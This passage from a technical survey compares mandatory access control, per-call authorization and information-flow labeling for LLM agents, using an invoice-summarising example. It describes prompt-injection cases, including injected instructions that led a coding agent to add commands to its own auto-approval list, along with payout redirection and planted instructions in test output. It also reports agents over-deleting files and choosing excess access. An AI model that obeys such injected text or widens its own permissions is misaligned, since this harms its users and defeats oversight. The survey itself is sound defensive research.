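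SELinux also has separate permissions for operations that the ordinary permission bits combine. The agent can create files in the output folder but not delete them, because the list includes neither of the two permissions that deletion requires. It could still overwrite a file there.

The policy must prevent `agent_t` from changing back to `user_t`, or a shell command could recover Ana's rights. It must also prevent the agent from asking one of her other processes, such as a task scheduler, to run a command for it. If the harness needs a key to reach the model provider, every shell in `agent_t` can read that key too. An administrator could prevent this with a second transition that gives shells a narrower domain than the harness.

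Copying a file can also expose its contents. According to CentOS's *TE Rules*, a new file takes its type from the folder that contains it, unless a rule specifies otherwise. If Ana copied her credentials into the invoice folder, the copy would normally have the type `docs_t`, and the agent could read it.

### Both checks must allow the access

SELinux adds to the permission bits and doesn't replace them. An operation succeeds only if both allow it:

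| Attempt | Permission bits | SELinux rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads an invoice | Allow | Allow | Succeeds |
| Agent reads Ana's SSH key | Allow | No rule | Fails |
| Agent reads a colleague's private file of type `docs_t` | Refuse | Allow | Fails |
| Ana's SSH program reads her key | Allow | Allow | Succeeds |

A mandatory rule can therefore restrict the access that Ana's permissions give the agent, but can't extend it. Red Hat's *Introduction* notes that the kernel checks the permission bits first. If they deny access, SELinux records no denial, so the attempt to access the colleague's file would not appear in its log.

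SELinux can be switched on without restraining an agent. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* shows that Red Hat Enterprise Linux assigns ordinary logins to a user category called `unconfined_u` by default. An agent that Ana started from such a login would normally run with few SELinux restrictions until somebody wrote a policy for it. SELinux also has a permissive mode that logs forbidden operations but lets them proceed.

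### AppArmor's path rules

AppArmor, the default mandatory system on Ubuntu and Debian, attaches a profile to a program and lists the paths the program may use. A simplified profile for the same task might read:

```
/usr/bin/invoice-agent {
  /home/ana/invoices/**    r,
  /home/ana/summaries/*    rw,
  /usr/bin/bash            ix,
}
```

Here `ix` means that a shell launched by the agent inherits the profile. The SSH key needs no entry because the profile denies access to any file it does not list. An administrator can read and check these lines much more easily than the SELinux version.

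The disadvantage is that one file can have several paths. A critic on the Linux kernel mailing list objected that a program may then get different permissions for the same file depending on the path it uses, and that rearranging folders changes the policy. If Ana moved her SSH key into the invoice folder, AppArmor would let the agent read it. Under SELinux, the key would normally keep the type `secrets_t`, because moving a file within one file system doesn't change its label.

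Many programs save a file by writing a new one and giving it the old name. A path rule still applies to the new file, but an SELinux label may be lost unless the folder or a special rule supplies the right one. The *AppArmor FAQ* points out that path rules can also cover files that don't exist yet and can be changed without relabelling the disk.

According to the AppArmor project's own comparison, SELinux covers more of the kernel. In Linux 6.19, SELinux used 217 of the points where a security module can check an operation, and AppArmor used 80. This count measures breadth, so a good AppArmor profile may still restrict an agent more than a loose SELinux policy.

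### SEAgent: mandatory policy for tool calls

Neither system tracks tool calls or which agent passed a message to which. SEAgent works at that level. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mandatory access control framework. SEAgent's policy language borrows from SELinux, but its rules govern tool calls.

In SEAgent, each tool has labels for the kind of object it acts on, the action it performs, how sensitive that action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Agents and document databases have labels too. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks sensitive writes after an agent has read unfiltered outside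 content.

The graph lets SEAgent catch a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described. In one of the paper's examples, a web-search agent from an untrusted source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, and it calls the unlocking tool. SEAgent blocks the call because the graph contains a path from the untrusted agent to that tool.

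On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped only two, both of which used Wikipedia before a sensitive action. In another test, with its memory component switched on, only 50% of SEAgent's tool calls in two-tool tasks were correct, against 74% for an unprotected agent. SEAgent did better than the unprotected agent in tasks with one tool and with three or more.

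The perfect score depends on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked. It also depends on Ji and colleagues' assumptions that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to. Both assumptions make the score less relevant to file damage. The second excludes plain mistakes, which far outnumber prompt injections in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

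SEAgent also has difficulty with Ana's invoices because it labels tools, not individual files, and the same file-reading tool may open both a supplier's invoice and Ana's own notes. If the tool is labelled as reading local objects, the rule about outside content will not match, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. An administrator could write a rule for the invoice folder's path, since rules can depend on a tool's arguments. That would not help with a shell command that starts a script, because the script's own file operations never appear in the graph.

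### ContractWarden: limits that a person confirms

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, move the check into the Linux kernel and have a person authorise the limits for each task. The person first declares a set of assets, which are files and folders that need protection. For each asset, a contract specifies one of three actions:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks file operations on the asset.
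- `no_egress` lets a process read the asset but then stops it from sending data over the network.

A language model may propose the contract, but a person has to confirm every entry before a privileged program installs its rules. The task's first process waits until the rules are in place, so no untrusted code can run before they apply. If any part of the installation fails, the process stays blocked.

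The `no_egress` restriction spreads, because otherwise a process could read a protected file and hand the contents to another process to send. Each process and file has a bit, E, which is 1 if the restriction applies. When process P writes to file F and process Q later reads F, the kernel updates the bits as follows:

E(F) ← E(F) ∨ E(P), and then E(Q) ← E(Q) ∨ E(F)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a bit can change from 0 to 1 but an ordinary task cannot change it back. The restriction also covers network connections that a process opened before it read the protected file.

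Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. The tests included renamed files, links, child processes and data passed through pipes. This is good evidence that the kernel part works as designed, but the team derived the tests from its own threat model and did not run realistic agent tasks. On programs that did little except open and read files, ContractWarden increased running time by 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. The percentage slowdown would probably be smaller for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model.

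ContractWarden does not protect undeclared assets, so if Ana forgot to declare her cloud credentials, the contract would not cover them. Even if she declared them, choosing `no_egress` might not be enough. The checks apply when a process uses the network itself, so they could miss a write to the shared drive, just as a sandbox with its network blocked would. Ana would be safer with `deny`. The team ran no user study, so it is unknown whether people choose well or approve the model's proposal without reading it.

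### ActPlane: rules that an agent writes

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents write rules that the kernel enforces. They argue that the agent closest to the task knows the details a useful rule needs, such as which command runs a project's tests. A rule can block an operation, kill the process responsible or only warn the agent. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, one rule stops an agent from recording a change in git unless the tests have passed since the last edit to the source code.

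ActPlane arranges rules in a hierarchy of domains, each covering a process and its descendants. If policy(D) is the set of rules in domain D, then:

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) ∪ local rules of D

An agent can add rules to its own domain but cannot remove or weaken the ones it inherits. The kernel checks every addition against this requirement.

In a test on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, ActPlane detected 77% of the rule violations, while three systems that check only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The gap came mainly from violations inside scripts and other programs that a tool call started. The three systems caught almost none of the violations hidden behind an innocent-looking command. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that broke no rule, usually because the model had written the rule too broadly.

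In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote the rules from the task description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, agents behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, a file's content or an online service, where the rules could not detect it. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

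ActPlane's overhead depends heavily on the workload. Zheng and colleagues measured an added 1.9% on a replay of an agent's actions, while Cui and colleagues measured 137% to 179% on their file-reading programs on a physical machine. Both results are plausible because ActPlane adds a small delay to each file operation, and the second test consisted almost entirely of such operations.

### Who may write an agent's policy

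A rule is mandatory for a program that cannot change it. The rules of the three agent systems therefore differ in which programs they are mandatory for, even when the kernel enforces them equally strictly.

| Rules | Who can write them | Can the governed agent loosen them? | Do they cover programs that a tool starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux policy for `agent_t` | Administrator | No | Yes |
| SEAgent | Developer or administrator, with exceptions from the user | Not if the policy files are out of its reach | No |
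| ContractWarden | A person, often from a model's proposal | No | Yes, for declared assets |
| ActPlane, loaded before the start | A person or a separate model | No | Yes |
| ActPlane, added during the task | The agent | Its own rules, but not inherited ones | Yes |

In ActPlane, Ana's agent can later disable a rule it writes for itself, so the rule isn't mandatory for that agent. It is mandatory for any sub-agent the agent starts, because the sub-agent inherits the rule and can't remove it. In their threat model, Zheng and colleagues likewise treat rules loaded before the agent starts as safety guarantees and describe an agent's own later rules only as "compliance assistance". If instructions in an invoice take control of the agent before it has restricted itself, the agent may never add any rules.

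A model can write mandatory rules, as long as the agent they govern cannot change them. In the test with 361 tasks, the model that wrote the rules saw only the task description, so text in a file could not influence it. The model could still misunderstand the task, in which case the kernel would enforce the wrong rule.

Ana can answer one of SEAgent's questions with "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules. Under Loscocco and colleagues' definition, that part of the policy is discretionary. The remaining rules may be mandatory for tool calls, but they fail Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked, because programs started by a tool can reach files without going through the check. If those programs can also write to SEAgent's policy files, the rules are not mandatory in practice.

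Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which injected instructions led the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. A mandatory rule that made this file read-only for the agent and any process it started would have stopped the edit.

### Fixed rules and unpredictable tasks

The main practical objection to mandatory policies is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need to do. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app has a developer, a fixed purpose and code that somebody can analyse, while an agent has only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a project tracker and then to summarise it. Only the first task needs write access. Working out the rights for the second task from the conversation is risky, because the conversation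 may by then contain hostile text from the issue. Clearing the conversation removes the risk but also loses the agent's work.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence of how common this problem is. They examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of 1,127 rules about actions or files that software could check, only 26% named everything needed to enforce them. Another 64% required knowledge of the project, and 9% depended on the current task or on permission from the user.

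One reply is to make only the stable rules mandatory. Ana's invoice work never requires her SSH key, whatever the suppliers send, so an administrator can forbid access to it without predicting the agent's steps. Each task can then have narrower rules within that boundary, as in ActPlane's hierarchy. The cloud credentials are still a difficult case, because some tasks may need them and others may not.

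Fixed rights may also limit agents' useful work less than the objection suggests. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) ran agents on seL4, a kernel small enough to verify mathematically, and limited them with capabilities that can be fixed before the system boots. On AgentDojo, successful prompt injections fell from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. Fixing the rights in advance also made it possible to check what a team of agents could do together. But AgentDojo has a known set of tools, so fixed rights are easier to use there than in a software project, where an agent may suddenly need a new program.

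Better error messages can make strict rules easier to work with. When ActPlane's messages included the broken rule and how to comply with it, the agent complied after 98% of detected violations, compared with 31% when the same kernel mechanism returned only a bare refusal. An agent that understands a refusal is more likely to find a permitted way to finish the task, so its user has less reason to turn the protection off.

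## Checking each request outside the model

The kernel receives little more than a path, an access mode and a user ID, but when the model emits a tool call, the harness has the tool's name, its arguments, the logged-in user and the request that started the task. Ordinary code in the harness, or in a separate program between the agent and its tools, can check all of these before the tool runs.

Tool exposure is the choice of which tools an agent may call, and per-call authorization is the decision whether a particular call may run. Once Ana's agent has a tool for writing files, per-call authorization determines whether it may write this content to this file, for this user and in this task. If the harness offers the tool and then writes to any path the model supplies, the model is in effect authorizing its own call.

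Checking the format of the arguments does not help, because the path of the summary and the path of Ana's SSH key are equally valid strings. A rule based only on the tool is too coarse. In an example from Siu and colleagues, deleting a certain file may be the clean-up a user asked for in one session but destroy data in another. The call is identical in both sessions, so a rule that ignores the task must allow both or refuse both.

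### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, for *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic looked for fixed code that, after the model emits a tool call, compares the actual argument values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if the comparison fails.

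None of the three did this by default, though developers can add their own checks. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server, whose code is not public.

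Mellafe Zuvic then built ScopeGate, a program that decides on each call without using a language model:

1. **Scope.** Refuse the call if the policy does not list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Refuse it if a protected argument, such as the account to pay, has a value outside the permitted set.
3. **Money ceiling.** Refuse it unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a limit.
4. **Idempotency.** If the tool requires a key that identifies the request, refuse the call without one. This limits repeated payments.
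5. **Default deny.** Allow only calls that pass every check, and treat any error as a refusal.

In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not in the permitted set. It also refused all 48 calls written to get past it. A model that received the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 rounds, and all failed. ScopeGate refused none of the 10 legitimate trials.

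The 48 calls had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted "not a number" as an amount because that value is never greater than the ceiling. The same researcher designed both the control and the tests. Ten legitimate trials are too few to show how often ScopeGate would obstruct real work. The tests covered payments, where the permitted set may be a single account number, whereas a file rule has to deal with folders, links and files that do not exist yet.

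### The same steps for Ana's files

Suppose Ana's request names the invoice folder and the file that should hold the summary. A file version of ScopeGate's policy might read:

```
list_folder(path)         path = /home/ana/invoices
read_file(path)           path is inside /home/ana/invoices
create_file(path, text)   path = /team/accounts/summary.txt
                          text is at most 50 KB
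                          no earlier create_file in this task
any other call            refuse
```

The size limit replaces the money ceiling, and the limit of one new file replaces the idempotency key. The harness has to resolve links before comparing paths, and then act on the same file it checked. The tool should create a file only if none exists under that name, so that it cannot overwrite a colleague's work.

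| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allowed | The path is inside the folder |
| Read a link in the invoice folder that leads to the credentials | Refused | The resolved path is outside the folder |
| Create the summary | Allowed | Every check passes |
| Create it a second time | Refused | The task has used its one new file |
| Delete an invoice | Refused | The policy lists no such tool |
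| Create the summary with a false total | Allowed | No check covers the figures |

The key stays out of the summary because the agent has no permitted way to read it. The 50 KB limit would not keep a stolen key out, since a key is far smaller. The policy for the shared agent at Ana's firm would also have to depend on which employee is logged in.

### Where the permitted set comes from

Someone has to supply the two paths in Ana's rule. An operator, such as her firm's administrator, can write a list of allowed and denied actions in advance. Course slides from UT Austin show a typical list for a coding agent. It allows commands such as `git status` and denies `sudo`, forced pushes and reads of the `.ssh` folder. The same list can be used for every task because it doesn't depend on what the task is.

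Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, found that a fixed list of forbidden paths and commands did little to stop agents from carrying out injected instructions. They had agents repair five small Python projects and planted instructions in places such as the documentation and the test output. The instructions called for ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file, that the repair did not need. The injected action took effect in 47 of 75 runs with no policy and in 46 with the list.

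CapScope derives the agent's permissions from the user's request. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call uses only the request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed limit on the agent's permissions. Within that limit, each sub-agent receives only the permissions its own step requires.

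A single policy tailored to the task in this way reduced successful injections to 33 of 75, and dividing it among the sub-agents reduced them to 3. The repair requires changing source code, so a shared policy lets every sub-agent change it, including the one that reads the poisoned test output. CapScope lets that sub-agent run tests but not edit files.

Agents under CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 with no policy. Two of the repairs failed because the prediction left out a necessary write permission. The average run took 316 seconds with CapScope and 145 without a policy, and in many runs the agent repeatedly tried actions that had been refused. All runs used one inexpensive model on small repairs, so the prediction may leave out more necessary permissions on larger projects.

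Suppliers name the invoices they send Ana, so one could hide instructions in a file name. Bouras and colleagues did not test this attack. Ana's harness could avoid the problem by giving the predicting model the folder's name but not the names or contents of the files in it.

Sometimes the user's request lacks the detail needed to check an agent's action. If Ana asked for one summary per supplier, the suppliers' names would appear only in the invoices. *TraceGrant* (2026) proposes that data found during a task may supply values, but the authority for an effect must come from the user's request. Under such a rule, an invoice could determine a new file's name but not its folder. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) has each online service infer from the user's wording which calls to expect. This assumes that the wording is unambiguous, but Ana's original request, to save a summary on the shared drive, did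 not name a file.

### Permissions that the user grants

Ana can also grant permissions herself. In AC4A, which Sharma and Grossman (2026) designed for tools and web pages, a permission pairs a resource with an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a folder covers everything in it. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application uses the arguments to compute which permissions the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user's grants cover all of them.

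How much a permission allows depends on how the application divides up its actions. In one of Sharma and Grossman's file examples, "write" covers creating, changing and deleting files, so permission to save a summary in the team's folder would let the agent delete everything there. A separate "create" action, which they use for calendars, would suit Ana better. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so the agent could use them for something else in a later task.

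Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. They deliberately triggered forbidden requests, and AC4A blocked them until the user granted access. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it would stop attacks or interrupt users. AC4A also depends on the application's function computing the right permissions, and its designers consider writing and maintaining these functions the main practical difficulty.

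Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to ask the user for as little as possible. Online services already group their operations into OAuth scopes, and MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the same operations and more. The agent submits a plan of calls, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one chosen scope permits each call in the plan

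Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope v and 0 if it does not, and the cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a storage service has one scope for listing and downloading files (cost 2), one for uploading (cost 1) and one for all of these plus overwriting and deleting (cost 5). Ana's task needs to list, download and upload. MiniScope requests the two narrow scopes because their total cost is 3, while the broad scope has a cost of 5. Ana can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always.

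This measure gives permission to delete no more weight than permission to list, although developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether two sets can tie for the lowest score. If they can, the formula cannot determine which of the two is safer.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. They compared its choices with those of language models asked to pick the least permission. Leading models of 2025 matched MiniScope in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-source models in 20% to 34%. Because MiniScope's own solver set the standard, these figures measure agreement with its formula and don't show how safe the choices are. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when, by the solver's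 calculation, 32 would have been enough. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

MiniScope does not check arguments within a granted scope. Once Ana allows uploads, the agent can upload any text anywhere the scope covers.

### When a model proposes the permissions

Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular to let a model set the limits on its own calls, because an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the limit too. AC4A has an optional mode that does this. When AC4A refuses a call in this mode, a model infers the missing permission and AC4A grants it automatically. Sharma and Grossman warn that the mode offers no security beyond a log.

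MiniScope has a milder form of the problem because its solver works from the agent's plan. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly calculates that the least access the new plan needs is full access to the mailbox and requests it from the user, so only the user's refusal can stop the deletion.

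Mellafe Zuvic would exclude model output from every part of a policy, even a policy that someone writes in advance. That would rule out CapScope, whose ceiling starts as a model's prediction. The ban seems stricter than the argument requires. If the predicting model has read only Ana's request, a supplier cannot influence it, and ordinary code can stop later changes from exceeding the ceiling. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a model drafts short-lived permissions and a fixed checker ensures that they only narrow what the user has authorized. This protects Ana's credentials only if the checker starts from what she authorized for the task, because her account as a whole can read them.

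Injected text can still influence which permissions an agent gets within the permission ceiling. Bouras and colleagues found that it could affect how the main agent described a subtask, and so which permissions the sub-agent received. A model that checks each call during the task has a similar weakness, because it reads text that the agent influences.

Even without an attacker, models tend to choose more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

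### AgentCap's permission for a single call

AgentCap issues a signed, short-lived token for each approved call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, set seven conditions for issuing one:

1. AgentCap has not quarantined the agent.
2. The policy lists the tool.
3. The protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The purpose that the model declares is one the policy permits for this tool.
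5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination of rights.

A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

The third condition goes further than a fixed list. AgentCap records where each value appeared and rejects a protected argument if its value appeared only in untrusted text. If the summary's path were protected, Ana's agent could use a path from her request but not one that appeared only in an invoice. The fourth condition is weaker, since a model under a supplier's influence can falsely declare any purpose on the list.

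The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. Three refusals in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write permissions after the second refusal and all its permissions after the third. Refusals caused by mistakes count too, so an agent that repeatedly gets a path wrong could lose access during legitimate work.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection:

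| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss in completed tasks, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the text of the agent's answer, and checks on tools cannot stop these. Others used a tool argument the policy did not protect or a source it did not label.

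The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and froze them before the test. An administrator rarely has a list of everything users will ask for, so policies for real work would probably fit less well. The attacks were also not designed to defeat AgentCap. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the researchers compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the policies during the task. Both stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents under attack completed 75% of the users' tasks with AgentCap and 60% with Progent. Progent's policies often refused legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

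### A command does not name its files

These checks work on the arguments of a tool call. Like SEAgent, they cannot identify the files that a script will open, because a call to run `python3 total.py` does not list them.

CapScope narrows the gap by splitting a compound command into its parts and checking each one, so permission to run the test program `pytest` does not extend to another command joined to it. But `pytest` runs the project's code, which can open other files. CapScope also permits search commands that can search outside the folders an agent may read. Bouras and colleagues therefore also recommend running the process in a sandbox.

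*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a case in which even the right list of files would not be enough. Roy uses a coding agent on fluid-flow simulation software. Some of the source files are confidential, so the agent must not read them, but the compiler has to. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user ID. Roy points out that a command specifies only which program to run, and the program specifies a file only when it opens it.

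Roy tried to protect two paths with a list of forbidden commands. Over five weeks, the list grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added 30 rules but no new commands, because fifteen commands had been forbidden for the protected folder but not for the protected file. The list also blocked too much. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, the agent had chained several commands and only one mentioned anything protected, but the harness refused the whole chain.

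An administrator could let the compiler's SELinux domain open the files and deny access to the agent's domain. The agent could still learn their contents from the compiler's output, since an error message may quote the rejected line and some compiler options print a whole file. Controlling what the agent learns would then require filtering the output as well as checking access to the files.

Ana's task is simpler because it may need only one outside program, to extract text from PDF invoices. Her harness could offer a tool that takes a single path, checks it and runs that fixed program in a sandbox, where the kernel would let it read only the invoice named in the call.

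## Labels stored with files: where data came from and where it may go

Access checks alone cannot stop Roy's compiler from passing confidential source lines to the agent in an error message. Information-flow control (IFC) addresses this by labeling data with how far it is trusted and who may receive it, and by carrying the label along as programs use the data. The compiler's output would then inherit the source files' label.

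*Parallax* (2026) notes that labels can catch actions that are harmful because of their content, which a check on an action's type and target cannot. For example, a summary of Ana's invoices and one that also includes her cloud credentials go to the same path through the same tool, but they would have different labels.

### How labels combine

IFC needs a way to compare two labels and a way to combine them. The comparison x ⊑ y means that y is at least as restrictive as x, so data with label x may flow to a place with label y. The join, x ⊔ y, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels with such an order and join forms a lattice.

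Two lattices are enough for most agent systems. The one for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. In the lattice for confidentiality, a label is the set of people who may read the data. Only somebody who may read both sources may read a text derived from them, so the join is the intersection of the two sets:

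{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Each additional source can only shrink the set of places the data may go. ContractWarden's bit E marks processes and files that may not send data over the network. Its two values form a lattice, with "or" as the join.

Two policies use these labels. Under the integrity policy, an agent may take an action only if the model chose it in a trusted context and with trusted arguments. Under the confidentiality policy, an agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A system can require an action to satisfy both policies, or it can accept either one. Accepting either one is a form of robust declassification, which lets confidential data go to an outsider only when no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it.

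It is harder to work out the label for a language model's output because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input affected it. The usual solution, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to label the output with the join of the labels on everything the model received. If Ana's trusted request and one untrusted invoice are both in the context, everything the model then writes is labeled untrusted.

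### From fixed levels to changing ones

The classic rules date from the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model protects secrets by giving each program and file a level, such as "secret" or "unclassified":

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is not above its own ("no read up").
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is not below its own ("no write down").

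The second rule stops a program with access to secrets from copying them into a public file, whoever asks it to. Kenneth Biba's model protects integrity with the opposite rules:

- A program may read only files that are at least as trustworthy as itself ("no read down").
- A program may write only to files that are no more trustworthy than itself ("no write up").

Because the integrity lattice places U above T, data may move from x to y in both models only if x ⊑ y.

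Fixed levels work poorly for agents. Under Biba's rules, a trusted agent could not open a supplier's invoice, while an untrusted agent could open it but could not change a trusted file at any point in the session. LOMAC, a system for Linux from 2000, used a variant called the low water mark. Under it, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Ana's agent would start trusted and lose the right to change trusted files when it opened the first invoice.

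Later systems reduced the amount of software that has to be correct for such rules to hold. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes an operating system with no superuser and no fully trusted code outside the kernel. In one demonstration, a virus scanner had to read private files, which tainted it and cut it off from the network. A separate 110-line program was allowed to remove the taint and report the result to the user. As long as that program was correct, the files stayed private even if the scanner had bugs.

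Flume brought similar labels to ordinary Linux processes, but it checks them when a program tries to read a file. It blocks the program from reading a confidential file while a public network connection is open, even if the program never uses that connection.

### How Flowsh labels a command

Earlier IFC systems for agents mostly covered tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extend the method to shell commands, whose effects nobody can reliably predict from the text. Flowsh lets the command run, observes what it reads and checks what it tries to change or send:

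1. **Start.** Flowsh receives the command and the label of the agent's context. If the agent has inserted stored values into the command, it receives their label too. It runs the command in a sandbox that can reach the outside only through monitored files and a network proxy.
2. **Observe the inputs.** A monitor in the kernel records every file that the command or any program it starts opens for reading, executes or receives already open. It also records directory listings. The proxy records every server that the command contacts.
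3. **Update the label.** Flowsh joins the label of each input into a single label for the whole command.
4. **Check network requests.** The proxy compares each request with the policy before sending it, using the label at that moment, and never sends a forbidden request.
5. **Check file changes.** Flowsh holds the command's changes apart from the real files until it ends, then compares the final label with the rule for each changed file. If every change is permitted, it applies them all. Otherwise it asks the user to accept or reject them together.
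6. **Pass the label on.** The changed files and the text that the command returns to the agent both get the final label.

For a command c that opens the files F and contacts the servers E, the final label is:

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e), taken over every f in F and every e in E

Requests that only fetch a web page go through the check as well, because the address can contain a secret.

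Flowsh overestimates influence where it cannot determine it exactly. It counts opening a file as reading all of it. It also ignores the order of reads and writes, so a file that a command reads last affects the label of a file it wrote first. If the monitor fails to record an access, the command gets the most restrictive label.

To make labels outlast the command, Flowsh stores them in extended attributes, small named fields that Linux keeps with a file's inode. The inode identifies the file whatever its path, so a label stays with the file when it is renamed or opened through a link. Labels also survive a restart, so a new conversation that reads yesterday's summary inherits the summary's label. When a command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the old label with the new one. Commands cannot set or remove labels, but Ana's other programs can, so the labels are reliable only if those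 programs don't do so wrongly.

Flowsh stores a separate label for file names on the folder that contains the files. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice's file name, and an agent that only listed the folder would still receive it as untrusted text.

### Ana's invoice under Flowsh

Suppose Ana's request is trusted and public, written (T, everyone). The invoices have the label (U, team), where "team" means Ana and her colleagues in accounting, and the credentials file has the label (T, Ana). Flowsh's policy gives each destination the most restrictive label it accepts:

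```
team folder          (U, team)
git hook scripts     (T, Ana)
any web address      (U, everyone) or (T, Ana)
```

A command may write to the team folder if its label ⊑ (U, team). The integrity part of this condition always holds because U (untrusted) is the top of the integrity lattice. The confidentiality part holds if everyone on the team may read the data. Web addresses follow the either-or policy, which accepts public data from any context and confidential data only from a trusted one.

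| What the command does | Its label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts text from the invoices | (U, team) | The text reaches the agent with this label |
| Writes the summary to the team folder | (U, team) | Allowed |
| Copies the credentials into the summary | (U, Ana) | Held for Ana's approval |
| Rewrites a git hook | (U, team) | Held for Ana's approval |
| Sends the summary to a web address | (U, team) | Blocked unless Ana approves |

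In the third row, reading the credentials reduces the permitted readers from the team to Ana, because team ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}. Other people can read the team folder, so the write fails the check. Blocking only network access would not stop this leak.

The protection depends on the rule for the team folder. In Kim and colleagues' example configuration, the agent's working folder accepts data of any confidentiality. If Ana started her agent in the team folder under those settings, the credentials could go into the summary without a confirmation prompt.

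A false total also passes, since it has the same label as a correct one. The label does help later if the supplier's hidden instruction ends up in the summary, because an agent that reads the summary under Flowsh next week will still treat it as untrusted.

Flowsh does little to prevent plain mistakes. An agent that has read only trusted files can still delete the wrong folder, because no untrusted data has influenced the command and the example configuration lets trusted commands change files anywhere. Labels would not have protected the developer whose agent followed directory links and deleted 48,218 files, provided the project's own files counted as trusted.

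### Tests with and without an approver

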